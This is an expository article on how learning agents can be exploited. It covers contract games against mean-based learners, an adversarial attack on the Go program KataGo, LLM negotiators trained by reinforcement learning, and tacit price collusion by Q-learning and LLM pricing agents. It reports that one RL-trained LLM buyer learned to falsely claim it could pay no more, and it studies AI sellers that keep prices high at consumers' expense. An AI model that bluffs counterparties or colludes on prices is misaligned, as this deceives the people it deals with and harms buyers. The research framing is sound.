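Researchers call these methods mean-based. A mean-based learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned if taken in every round so far, and it rarely picks an action whose total is clearly behind the best. In the formal definition, which Guruganesh and colleagues take from earlier work on auctions, a learner is γ-mean-based over T rounds if it picks an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total trails another's by more than γT. With γ = 0.01 and 300 rounds, an action that trails by more than 3 has at most a 1% chance of being picked. The learner is mean-based if this holds with a γ that shrinks to zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights is one example. It gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its total.

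Suppose such an agent plays the contract game for 300 rounds. The principal offers a shade more than 6 for the first 100 rounds and nothing after that. The running totals, rounded, are:

| After round | Idle | Moderate | Hard | Agent's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 160 | 160 | hard, then moderate almost at once |
| 200 | 0 | 80 | −160 | moderate |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | −480 | (end) |

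The agent works hard for 100 rounds because hard work's running total is slightly higher than moderate work's. Once the bonus stops, hard work loses 3.2 a round and moderate work loses 0.8, so the agent switches to moderate work. Moderate work's total takes 200 rounds to fall from 160 to zero, and idling doesn't look better to the agent until then.

The principal earns 3.2 a round in the first stage and 4 a round in the second, an average of 3.73. The agent earns 160 in the first stage and loses all of it in the second. A perfect agent would have idled from round 101 and kept the 160, and the principal would have averaged 1.07.

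A principal that fixes this plan in advance should therefore be at least 80% sure that the agent is mean-based. It can be much less sure if it is able to change the plan later. An agent that works moderately has only a 0.6% chance of failing ten times in a row, so after ten straight failures the principal can conclude that the agent is idling and offer a bonus of 2 from then on. The failed attempt then costs the principal about 0.11 a round, averaged over the 300 rounds. Success would gain it 0.53 a round, so the attempt is worthwhile if the chance that the agent is mean-based is above about one in six.

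The exploited agent's regret, the usual measure of its mistakes, is 0. It earned 0, and it would also have earned 0 by idling or working moderately throughout, while hard work throughout would have lost 480. But the agent did make a mistake that swap regret measures. Swap regret is the most an agent could have gained by replacing every use of one or more of its actions with other actions. This agent's swap regret is 160, because it would have earned that much more by keeping its hard work and replacing all its moderate work with idling.

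A shorter memory would limit the agent's losses but cause more sampling errors. If the agent counted only the last 20 rounds, it would stop after 14 unpaid rounds and lose 11.2 over those rounds instead of 160.

### Which learners are open to this

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study the same question for any repeated game with finitely many actions and two players, whom they call the optimiser and the learner. They first show that, against any no-regret learner, the optimiser can guarantee itself an average payoff as close to the Stackelberg value as it likes, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant (always matched or beaten by some mix of the others). The optimiser does this by adding a small safety margin to its best commitment, so that the learner can give wrong replies in only a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero.

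The optimiser cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, or if the learner has only two actions. Suppose the agent in the contract game can only idle or work hard. It then works hard from a bonus of 4, and the Stackelberg value is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. If the principal offers a bonus of 8 for 100 rounds and then nothing, the agent builds up a total of 320 and works hard for another 100 rounds before the total runs out. Over the 200 rounds the bonus averages 4 and the principal earns 160 + 800 = 960, or 4.8 a round, the same as if it had offered a bonus of 4 throughout.

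The extra profit arises because, with three actions, the agent can switch to work that takes less effort but is still useful to the principal. Deng and colleagues use their own example to prove that such games exist. In each cell below, the first number is the optimiser's payoff, the second is the learner's, and ε is a tiny positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
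| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimiser loses 2. The Stackelberg value is 0.

Against a mean-based learner, the optimiser plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. In the first half, the learner settles on Left, and the total payoff it would have got from Middle falls by 1 a round. In the second half, Left's total soon falls below Right's. Middle is now the best reply, but its total takes the entire second half to recover. The learner therefore plays Right almost until the end, and the optimiser earns 2 a round in that half, an average of 1 over the whole game. In the contract game, by contrast, the learner keeps choosing an action after it stops paying, because its past record is good.

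A learner without swap regret is safe from both schemes. If we group the rounds by the learner's action and average the optimiser's play within each group, the learner's action must be close to a best response to that average. Otherwise the learner would have gained by replacing the action throughout the group, and so would have swap regret. Each group therefore looks like a commitment by the optimiser followed by a best response from the learner, and cannot earn the optimiser more than the Stackelberg value per round.

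Known methods can turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret, but the resulting algorithm learns more slowly. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) gives standard bounds for both kinds of algorithm. Under these bounds, an agent with 100 actions needs about 100 times as many rounds to reach a given level of swap regret per round as to reach the same level of ordinary regret per round.

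### Free-fall contracts

Finding the optimiser's best plan against a mean-based learner is hard in general. The learner's running totals determine what it does next, so the optimiser has to steer these totals along the most profitable path. Deng and colleagues left open whether anyone can compute that path. Guruganesh and colleagues solved the problem for contracts in which a task either succeeds or fails. The principal's best plan is to offer one fixed contract for a certain share of the rounds and then pay nothing. They call this a free-fall contract because, once the pay stops, the agent falls from its most productive action to its least productive one, passing through those in between.

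The agent's choice depends only on the average bonus so far, so money paid early affects every later round. The proof takes an arbitrary schedule of bonuses and simplifies it without reducing the principal's profit. If the agent takes the same action throughout a stretch of rounds, the principal can replace the bonuses in that stretch with their average. If the agent is indifferent between two actions, a tiny extra payment makes it choose the more productive one. The agent can't skip an action when moving up or down. After these steps, the agent's actions only move down, and the most profitable schedule of this kind pays everything at the start. In the contract game, the best free-fall contract averages 3.73, so no other schedule beats the plan described above.

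Being mean-based can also benefit the agent. If the game lasts 250 rounds instead of 300 and the principal again stops paying after 100, the principal averages 3.68 and the agent 0.16. Both do better than the 3.2 and 0 they would get with a fixed bonus of 2, though the agent would much prefer a fixed bonus of 6. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that in some contract problems both sides gain even when the principal chooses the schedule best for itself, and that these gains can be arbitrarily large. In such a problem, an agent's owner might prefer mean-based learning, even though it is the cruder method.

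The principal also has to know roughly when the game will end. If it plans for 300 rounds and the game lasts 3,000, it can offer a bonus of 2 for the remaining 2,700 rounds, but its average over the whole game falls to 3.25. Guruganesh and colleagues show that if the range of possible lengths is wide enough, the advantage a principal can guarantee shrinks to almost nothing. A narrower range leaves some of it. If the principal knows only that the game will last between 300 and 900 rounds, it can offer a bonus of 6 for the first 200 rounds, nothing for the next 400 and 2 after that, and average at least 3.47 whenever the game ends.

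For tasks with more than two possible outcomes, a free-fall contract is the best schedule only if the principal scales all its payments up or down together. A principal that can also change how payments depend on the outcome can sometimes do better.

### What a learner's errors cost and add

Lin and Chen connect learning to the approximate best responses that the one-shot safety margin allows for. If the principal repeats the same offer, an agent with total regret R over T rounds acts like an agent that falls short of its best response by R/T on average. The principal can therefore choose a margin from a bound on R, without knowing the agent's algorithm.

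Suppose the average shortfall is 0.01. At a bonus of 2.45, idling lowers the agent's payoff by 0.18, so it can idle in at most 5.6% of rounds, and the principal secures about 2.85. This is 0.35 less than the Stackelberg value, or 35 times the agent's shortfall. If the shortfall drops a hundredfold to 0.0001, the principal's loss drops only tenfold, to about 0.036. Lin and Chen prove that in general the loss is at most proportional to the square root of the average shortfall, R/T, and that in some games no strategy avoids a loss of that order. With good algorithms, R grows like the square root of T, so halving the principal's possible loss takes 16 times as many rounds.

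The agent's errors can reduce the principal's earnings much more than they can increase them. Against an agent with no swap regret, the principal's gain over the Stackelberg value is at most proportional to the agent's average shortfall, even if the principal knows the algorithm and changes its offers over time. In the contract game, each unit the agent gives up adds at most 2 to the principal's earnings, so a shortfall of 0.01 can add at most 0.02. Errors do the most harm when the agent nearly always does the right thing but occasionally makes a mistake that barely lowers its own reward and severely lowers the principal's earnings.

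This cap can fail if the agent has private information. In an auction, for example, a bidder knows what the item is worth to it and the seller does not. Earlier work on such games found that an optimiser can sometimes earn far more than the Stackelberg value even when the agent has no swap regret. A purchasing agent with a secret budget also has private information, so having no swap regret does not guarantee that it is safe from exploitation.

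### When the agent's payoffs are unknown

In all these schemes, the principal knows the agent's costs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, study an optimiser that does not know the learner's payoffs and find that it may fail to reach even the Stackelberg value. They construct two games that differ only in those payoffs. For any method the optimiser uses, there is a no-regret learner against which it falls short of the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the games.

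A version of the contract game without hard work shows how this can happen. Suppose the principal knows only that moderate work costs the agent either 0.8 or 1.6 per round. If the cost is 0.8, the best bonus is 2 and the principal earns 3.2. If it is 1.6, the best bonus is 4 and the principal earns 2.4. Suppose the cost is really 0.8, but the agent idles at any bonus below 4. If the principal tests low bonuses for only a few rounds, the agent builds up little regret, and the principal concludes that it must pay 4. It then earns 0.8 less than it could in every remaining round. A long test would force a no-regret agent to start working, but if the cost is really 1.6, the principal earns nothing during the test.

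The optimiser can still succeed if it knows something about how the learner updates its policy. Zhang and colleagues show this for a learner with two actions that always shifts towards the better one. From the direction of the shift, the optimiser can work out whether the current bonus is above or below the tipping point, where the better action changes. By testing the middle of the remaining range each time, it can narrow a range of 0 to 10 to a width of about 0.01 in ten tests. It can then commit to a bonus slightly above the tipping point for the rest of the game. They also solve the case where the learner uses a gradient method from a particular family and the optimiser knows its settings. An agent's owner therefore has a reason to keep the agent's costs and learning algorithm secret.

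### A champion that an amateur could beat

Unlike a no-regret learner, a trained network with fixed weights does not adapt when it keeps losing, so an opponent that finds a mistake can provoke it repeatedly. The best-known demonstration is a 2022 attack by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues on KataGo, a freely available program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They trained a second program purely to beat KataGo and let it consult a copy of KataGo's network. This attacker won most of its games against strong versions of KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker.

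The attacker's most successful method was to lead KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until the attacker had surrounded and captured it. A strong human player later learned the method and beat top programs without a computer's help.

To defend against the attack, KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024, some of the original researchers tested this defence, along with a different type of network and repeated training against new attackers. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with new versions of the ring.

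A program's win rate is an average over the opponents it happens to meet, whereas its exploitability depends on the opponent that does best against it. Suppose a program misjudges a certain kind of position and loses whenever it arises. If such positions arise by chance in one game in 1,000, the fault lowers the program's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. But an opponent that can bring one about in nine games out of ten will win at least nine out of ten. Training by self-play may never reveal the fault, because a copy of the program misjudges these positions too and does not aim for them.

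Go is a constant-sum game, so Deng and colleagues' result applies to it in principle. An optimiser could not keep beating a no-regret learner by more than perfect play would allow. But that guarantee depends on the learner doing about as well over time as any fixed strategy it could have used, and Go has far too many strategies to learn about by playing.

### Buyers trained to bargain

Negotiation gives an exploiter a direct financial reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer by letting it haggle over 802 real products with a seller whose weights stayed fixed. Both started as the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The buyer had a secret budget and the seller a secret cost. The buyer's reward for a deal was

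reward = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

When a profitable deal is possible, the buyer scores 1 if it pays only the seller's cost and 0 if it spends its whole budget. It also scores 0 if there is no deal, and −1 if it offers more than its budget or breaks the required format.

The untrained buyer tended to open close to its budget. During training, it first lowered its opening offers so much that many sellers refused to deal. It then raised them a little, and later lowered them again while keeping the seller talking for longer. By the end, it closed about 90% of the possible deals. For one product with a list price of $70 and a buyer's budget of $56, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and offered the full $56 on its next turn. The trained buyer opened at $10 and closed at $30, after falsely telling the seller that it could go no higher. The reward did not penalise bluffing.

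Liu and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, on 128 products that neither training nor tuning had used:

| Seller | Trained buyer's reward | GPT-5.4 buyer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The seller used in training | 0.766 | 0.402 |
| Seller told to beg | 0.695 | 0.380 |
| Seller told to insult the buyer | 0.499 | 0.126 |
| Seller told to refuse nearly all offers | 0.117 | −0.001 |
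| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 0.182 |

The result against GPT-5.4 is the most informative, because the trained buyer had never negotiated with that seller before. Its lead was smaller than against its training partner but still large, so it had learned more than the quirks of one opponent. It closed fewer deals than the GPT-5.4 buyer, 75.0% against 91.4%. Since a failed negotiation scores zero, these figures also give a rough estimate of the seller's share of the available surplus, which fell from about 0.73 against the GPT-5.4 buyer to 0.34 against the trained buyer. The trained buyer gained only about 0.23 of the 0.39 that the seller lost, and the rest was lost because more deals failed.

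A one-line instruction to be stubborn took away most of the trained buyer's gains (fourth row), which suggests an easy defence. A seller would still have to check how many sales to other customers it loses by refusing nearly everything.

Reinforcement learning does not always produce a hard bargainer. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, first trained two smaller Qwen3 models to imitate synthetic negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed frontier model then restored the number of deals but eroded the gain in surplus. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal. Liu and colleagues' reward did make that distinction, which may explain why their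 buyer learned to hold out, although the two projects also differed in model size and opponents.

### Exploiting the exploiter

Once a trained exploiter's weights are frozen, it too becomes a fixed target. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the seller, again a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, bargained with three buyers at once. All three were frozen copies of a buyer trained by reinforcement learning on one-to-one bargaining, apparently the buyer just described. One had a budget of at least the list price and the others had less, but all three had to open at 25% to 30% of the list price, so their first offers revealed little. The seller could send seven messages in all, with at most three to any one buyer.

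In this market, the seller's reward was its profit as a share of the gap between its cost and the list price. After training, the seller's reward averaged 0.580, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.1 set to reason at length. In the deals it closed, the trained seller captured 70% of the gap, compared with 18% for GPT-5.1.

The winning method could be as simple as repeating the list price. In one sample negotiation, the seller did this for an item that cost it $18.75 and was listed at $34.99. The buyer, which had a budget of $38.37, raised its offer from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. The stubborn seller in the earlier experiment had already exposed the same weakness.

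The paper is only partly convincing when it says that untrained models do badly because they fail to explore the pool of buyers. GPT-5.1 contacted an average of 2.94 of the three buyers, more than the trained seller's 2.47, but it used their replies poorly. Only 38% of its deals were with the buyer who had the largest budget, compared with 99.5% for the trained seller.

The trained seller's lead narrowed in a second test with five buyers, nine messages and free opening offers, where it scored 0.540 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.400. GPT-5.1 closed 95.1% of its negotiations and the trained seller only 70.7%, but the trained seller again earned much more per deal. The richest buyer now made the highest opening offer 63.7% of the time, which made that buyer easier for every model to find. The buyers came from three snapshots of a single training run, although Liu and colleagues describe them as diverse.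 The test therefore gives little indication of how the seller would do against buyers trained by another firm, which might not give way to a repeated list price.

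## Can imperfect learners keep prices high without a plan to collude?

An agent that overlooks a better action usually earns less, but two competing sellers that overlook the same action can both earn more. Suppose two shops sell similar goods, and each charges either a high or a low price every day. Each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it takes nearly all the customers and earns 5, while the other earns nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the only equilibrium for a single day is for both to charge the low price. But if both shops start at the high price and never discover that undercutting is more profitable, they will keep earning 3 each.

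Shops can also keep prices high on purpose. Suppose each charges the high price until the other undercuts it, and the low price from then on. A shop that undercuts gains 2 once and loses 1 on every later day, which isn't worth it if its discount factor is above 2/3. Economists call this tacit collusion if the shops reach it without an agreement. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) notes that most jurisdictions allow it. Buyers pay the same high price whether or not the shops do this on purpose, and since 2020 researchers have disagreed about which explanation fits simple pricing programs.

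### Learning prices from a table

Most of this research uses Q-learning, a method that stores what it has learned in a table. Each row is a situation and each column is a price. The number in a cell, Q, estimates the discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and the best-looking prices afterwards. After each round, the program changes only the cell for the price it has just charged:

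new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + γ × highest Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets the weight of the latest result, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose a shop with α = 0.15 counts only today's profit, so γ = 0. In its table, the high price has a value of 3 and the low price has a value of 2. One day it tries the low price while the other shop charges the high one, and it earns 5. The value of the low price rises to 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 5 = 2.45. That is still below 3, so the shop goes back to the high price. It would take three such undercuts in total to raise the low price's value above 3.

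In the usual version, the program explores by picking a random price with probability ε, and otherwise picks the price with the highest Q. The designer lowers ε over time until exploration stops. A single Q-learner in a fixed environment will find the best policy if it tries every price in every situation often enough, but two Q-learners that face each other have no such guarantee, because each one's environment changes as the other learns.

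### A price war after a forced cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which two Q-learning programs competed. Each product cost 1 to make, and each program chose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The competitive price, meaning the equilibrium of a single round, was about 1.47, and the price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was about 1.93. Each program remembered both prices from the previous round, so it could face 225 situations and had to learn 3,375 values, one for each price in each situation.

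In the main experiment, the two programs chose prices at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds and 2% of the time after a million. Each session ended when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds. Averaged over 1,000 sessions, the programs' profits ended 85% of the way from the competitive level to the joint maximum. With three programs the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through prices.

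High profits could have come from a failure to optimise, so Calvano and colleagues tested how the trained programs responded to a price cut. They forced one program to undercut the other for a single round, then let both follow their learned rules. The other program cut its price in the next round, for instance from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both prices climbed back over about five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program that undercut its rival earned less than if it had kept its price.

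Calvano and colleagues read this as punishment, and other results supported that reading. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, which gave little weight to losses from a future price war, the extra profit fell to 16% of the possible gain. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish, earned only slightly more than competitive profits. After a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering. The researchers argue that this further fall makes sense as punishment but would be odd in a system that simply drifts back to its earlier prices.

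### Never finding the undercut

Alternatively, the programs may keep prices high because they have not learned that undercutting is profitable. Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration rather than to sophisticated strategy. Bichler and colleagues report that Abada and co-authors later found that Q-learners do not keep prices high if they explore enough.

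Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that this can happen even to programs that start with no information. In the two-shop example, suppose every value in the shops' tables is zero and they choose at random on the first day. With probability 1/4, both pick the high price, earn 3 and raise its value above zero. If exploration then stops, each shop will charge the high price forever, because the low price's value in its table is still zero. With the same probability, both pick the low price on the first day and keep charging it.

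Chica and colleagues prove this for any number of sellers and any finite list of prices, and give a minimum probability. That minimum counts only the case in which every seller charges the same high price in every round of exploration, which becomes very unlikely when exploration is long. The proof shows that sellers can get stuck at high prices by accident, but not that they often do. They also describe tables that produce real punishment, so their theory allows for both explanations.

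Sellers get stuck in this way because Q-learning updates only its estimate for the price just charged. Asker and co-authors tested a version that updates its estimates for all prices after every round, based on what each would have earned. When both shops charge the high price, this program can calculate that the low price would have earned 5, so it learns to undercut without having tried it. In their simulations with short-sighted sellers, this change brought prices down to the competitive level. The method requires the seller to know something about how customers respond to prices.

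Short-sighted sellers have no reason to fear a price war, so these simulations can't establish what happens when sellers are patient and remember past prices, as in the original experiment.

### What happens when researchers test the punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and then tested the trained programs with learning switched off. The average price was 1.78, about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the price that maximises joint profit. Profit rises more slowly near that maximum, so two sellers at this price would get about 86% of the possible extra profit, almost exactly the original figure. Forcing one program to cut its price again started a price war, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

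They then forced one program to raise its price instead. The other program still cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, to about 1.51 on average. Starting a price war when a rival raises its price seems a poor way to discourage undercutting. Epivent and Lambin, who had found the same pattern earlier, point out that such a rule can be part of an equilibrium, although no one has documented human sellers colluding this way.

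The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it looks. Once learning stops, each pair of prices determines the next, so prices must eventually settle or repeat a cycle. In 89% of the pairs of programs, all 225 starting points led to the same final prices or cycle, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar share, 92%, and took this to mean that their programs reliably resume cooperation.

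To see how much of this came from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested pairs of untrained sellers, whose tables they filled with random numbers. These pairs returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, taking 14 rounds on average, while the trained pairs did so 99% of the time, taking five. Training therefore made the return faster and more reliable, but a return alone doesn't show that the sellers have learned to punish.

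In another test, each trained program faced a scripted seller that charged a high price until its opponent undercut it, then charged the competitive price from then on. Of the 2,048 trained programs, 77% undercut this seller within four rounds and never returned to cooperation. They evidently had no general rule for avoiding punishment. The result is weaker evidence of how they treated their own training partner, because the scripted seller put them in situations they had rarely met in training.

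The researchers also compared each program's replies to its rival's last price with the replies that would earn the most in a single round. The rank correlation averaged 0.18 (1 means the two always rise together, 0 that they are unrelated) and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across programs. The low average is weak evidence against punishment, because a deliberate punisher would also depart from the best single-round replies. The wide range suggests that training left many of the replies close to arbitrary. The tables were large enough to hold better rules, since the researchers wrote two working punishment strategies into tables of the same size.

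### The cut that would have paid

The strongest evidence in the audit concerns profit. Calvano and colleagues' main test covered a seller that undercuts for one round and then returns to its old rule, but a seller that anticipated the price war could do better. Suppose one of our shops answers an undercut by charging the low price for one day, then returns to the high price whatever happens. If the other shop undercuts for a day and immediately returns to the high price, it earns 5 and then 0, less than the 6 it would have earned by keeping the high price on both days. If it also charges the low price on the second day, it earns 5 and then 2. It can repeat this to average 3.5 a day instead of 3.

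Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best such plan for every trained program against its own partner. Following that plan would have raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best response, and both programs were doing so in only one pair. The price war therefore discouraged a naive undercut but not a well-planned one. The programs kept their prices high because they had stopped exploring and never found the better plan.

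This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that both programs played best responses in about half of their sessions and that the average shortfall was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation let a program change one price at a time and then return to its learned rule. That is plausible, because Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations, and the equations for a full best response are not linear. A program can gain nothing from any single price change on its usual path and still gain from a longer series of changes.

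Finding the best plan requires knowing the partner's entire table, which a real competitor would not have. The main set of programs trained for a fixed two million rounds, but when the researchers trained five pairs until their rules stopped changing, as in the original study, the available gain fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to show whether longer training would remove the gain.

In both studies, the programs' cooperation depended on the partner they had trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs, average prices fell to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the joint maximum. Calvano and colleagues had earlier done the same while letting the programs keep learning. The extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% of the possible gain, but the programs then regained much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

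### A faster learner that sometimes punishes

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) provides better evidence that some programs respond strategically. It uses a newer method, soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates the value of prices and another chooses them. A result at one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices, so learning is faster. Q-learning needs about a million rounds in this market, which would take more than a century if prices changed hourly. Frick's sellers needed about 50,000 rounds, or roughly six years.

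Across 100 runs, the extra profit averaged about 30% of the possible gain, much less than with Q-learning. Frick then forced each seller in turn to undercut its rival for one round, and found the cut unprofitable in 36% of the tests. In those cases, the rival lowered its price at once, and both sellers then raised their prices step by step, each matching the other. When Frick extended these cuts to five rounds, 83% remained unprofitable.

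In the one run that Frick maps in detail, both sellers went back to the high price after a small price cut but settled near the competitive price after a large one. This is closer to what we would expect from a seller that punishes serious undercutting than the behaviour of most Q-learning pairs in the audit, which ended up at the same prices after any disturbance.

The 36% suggests collusion only in combination with high prices and a visible price war, and it doesn't measure how often sellers learned to collude. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, the share of unprofitable cuts was even higher, at 41%. A seller near the competitive price has almost nothing to gain from a cut, so tiny differences decide whether it is profitable.

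Frick also stresses that profitable price cuts gained very little, typically hundredths of a percent. But his table averages the gain from one round of undercutting over 100 rounds, so the mean gain of 0.06% would be about 6% of a single round's profit. The audit found the largest gains when it calculated the best long-term plan against each seller. Frick did not make that calculation, so his results do not show that his successful sellers would pass that test.

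He also mentions that proximal policy optimisation, another modern method, reached more than 80% of the possible extra profit in about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever its rival did. A more advanced method may therefore produce high prices without learning to punish its rival.

### Which results depend on Q-learning?

The high prices are much less common with some other learning methods. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) study mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose average past reward is clearly below that of the best action. They prove that in several standard markets with identical sellers, sellers that learn this way end up at the competitive price or one step away from it.

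In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, most other learning methods also reached competitive prices. The main exceptions were Q-learning and UCB, a bandit algorithm that gives untried options a bonus. Two sellers using the same version of UCB tend to try the same prices at the same time, so neither learns what happens when it alone is cheaper. They have no memory of each other's prices, so they cannot be punishing each other. When UCB was paired with a different method, prices soon became competitive, and with more than three UCB sellers, prices were much closer to the competitive level.

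The number of available prices matters too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the amount of training. In the audit, going from 15 prices to 100 reduced the average price from 64% to 24% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues found that agents with 100 prices still earned 70% of the possible extra profit, about twice what the audit's average price would yield. A table for 100 prices has a million cells, and the audit's agents had only two million rounds to fill it.

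Bichler and colleagues say there is little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing, so we cannot infer from these simulations how common the problem is in real markets.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that simulated pricing agents built on large language models also quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of the prompt affected how high. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it sets prices, so the gradual lock-in of a Q-table can't explain the high prices. The model may instead avoid price cuts because of what it learned from text about price wars. Researchers could run most of the audit's tests on these agents, since the tests require only a finished program and a simulated market.

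### What should a regulator test for?

The dispute matters in practice because different tests catch different sellers. The table applies four tests to pairs of shops that follow the same rule, with a discount factor close to 1:

| Rule both shops follow | Is the price above the competitive level? | Does a shop retaliate when the other undercuts it? | Could a shop earn more against the other's actual rule? | Could a shop earn more if the other's prices stayed the same? |
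|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | yes | no | yes | yes |
| High, but low for ever after an undercut | yes | yes | no | yes |
| High, but low for one day after an undercut | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Always low | no | no | no | no |

A regulator that looks only for retaliation would clear the first pair, although its customers pay as much as those of the second. A regulator that looks for sellers failing to maximise profit would catch the first pair but clear the second, a successful cartel, because the threat of a permanent price war makes keeping the price high the most profitable choice for each member.

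Many economists call high prices collusion only if there is a scheme of reward and punishment behind them. Abada and co-authors object that high prices harm consumers whatever rule produced them. A regulator could avoid the argument about motives by testing the price level directly, but it would have to know the competitive price. That is easy in a simulation but hard in a real market, where costs and demand are uncertain.

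One way round this is to compare markets. Bichler and colleagues report that a study of German petrol stations found that margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations once both had adopted pricing software, while local monopolies' prices did not change. This suggests that the software weakened competition, but either explanation of the high prices could account for that weakening.

The test in the last column measures regret. If both shops charge the high price for 100 days, each earns 300. Either one would have earned 500 by charging the low price throughout while the other's prices stayed the same. Its regret is the difference, 200, whether it overlooked the undercut or feared a price war. The regulator would need to estimate how many customers a lower price would have attracted, but it wouldn't need to know why the seller kept its price high. It would then have to decide whether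 to penalise a seller that may only be bad at pricing. Existing law against agreements gives it little basis for doing so.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which was never possible with human managers. The audit shows that testing the program with a forced price cut would not be enough. An authority would also need to test it with forced price rises, unfamiliar competitors and the most profitable long-term deviation.

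How firms set up their pricing programs might be evidence of intent. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, simulated designers who each choose a Q-learner's learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor. When each designer's choice was a best response to the other's, prices were erratic and only slightly above competitive levels. Very high prices required settings that the designers would not have chosen independently. They therefore propose a legal test of whether competitors chose their settings separately or someone coordinated them, as a platform could if it supplied pricing software to all its sellers.

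Independent choices still don't guarantee competitive prices. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) lets each firm choose only how much its Q-learner explores, and he measures the result by long-run average profit. He proves that in every equilibrium both firms earn more than they would at competitive prices. Each firm explores more than would be best for the two together, because this helps its program exploit the other's, but the extra exploration reduces their joint gain without eliminating it. This is compatible with the small price increase that Carissimo and colleagues found, because he doesn't claim that the gain must be large.

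A regulator could also try to break up the pairing by requiring firms to retrain their programs or by encouraging new competitors to enter. The audit suggests that this would end the cooperation at first. However, programs that keep learning could restore it, and customers would pay higher prices again as that happened. Some programs might not need to relearn anything, since Eschenbaum and co-authors found that Q-learners that remembered only their own last price kept prices high even with partners they had not trained with.

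## Which models of imperfect choice fit AI agents?

To improve on a safety margin, another party needs to know how often an agent makes each mistake and how that rate changes with the payoffs. Economists use statistical models to estimate these rates for human players, and researchers have recently fitted several of the models to language models.

### Logit choice

In the most widely used model, logit quantal response, an agent picks action a with probability

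P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(a′))

Here U(a) is the expected payoff of action a, and the sum runs over all actions. The parameter λ measures precision. An agent with λ = 0 picks every action equally often, and an agent with a very high λ almost always picks the best one. The odds of one action over another are exp(λ × difference in expected payoff). With λ = 5, an action is 2.7 times as likely as another if its expected payoff is 0.2 higher, and 148 times as likely if it is 1 higher.

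Researchers estimate λ by finding the value that makes the recorded choices most probable. If an agent in the contract game works hard in 88 of 100 rounds at a bonus of 7 and moderately in the other 12, the estimate is about 5. At other bonuses, such an agent behaves as follows:

| Bonus b | Idles | Works moderately | Works hard | Principal earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 1.60 |
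| 2.5 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 0.1% | 2.20 |
| 3.25 | 7.6% | 92.1% | 0.4% | 2.51 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 96.5% | 1.8% | 2.40 |
| 6 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 2.40 |
| 6.3 | 0.0% | 35.4% | 64.6% | 2.44 |

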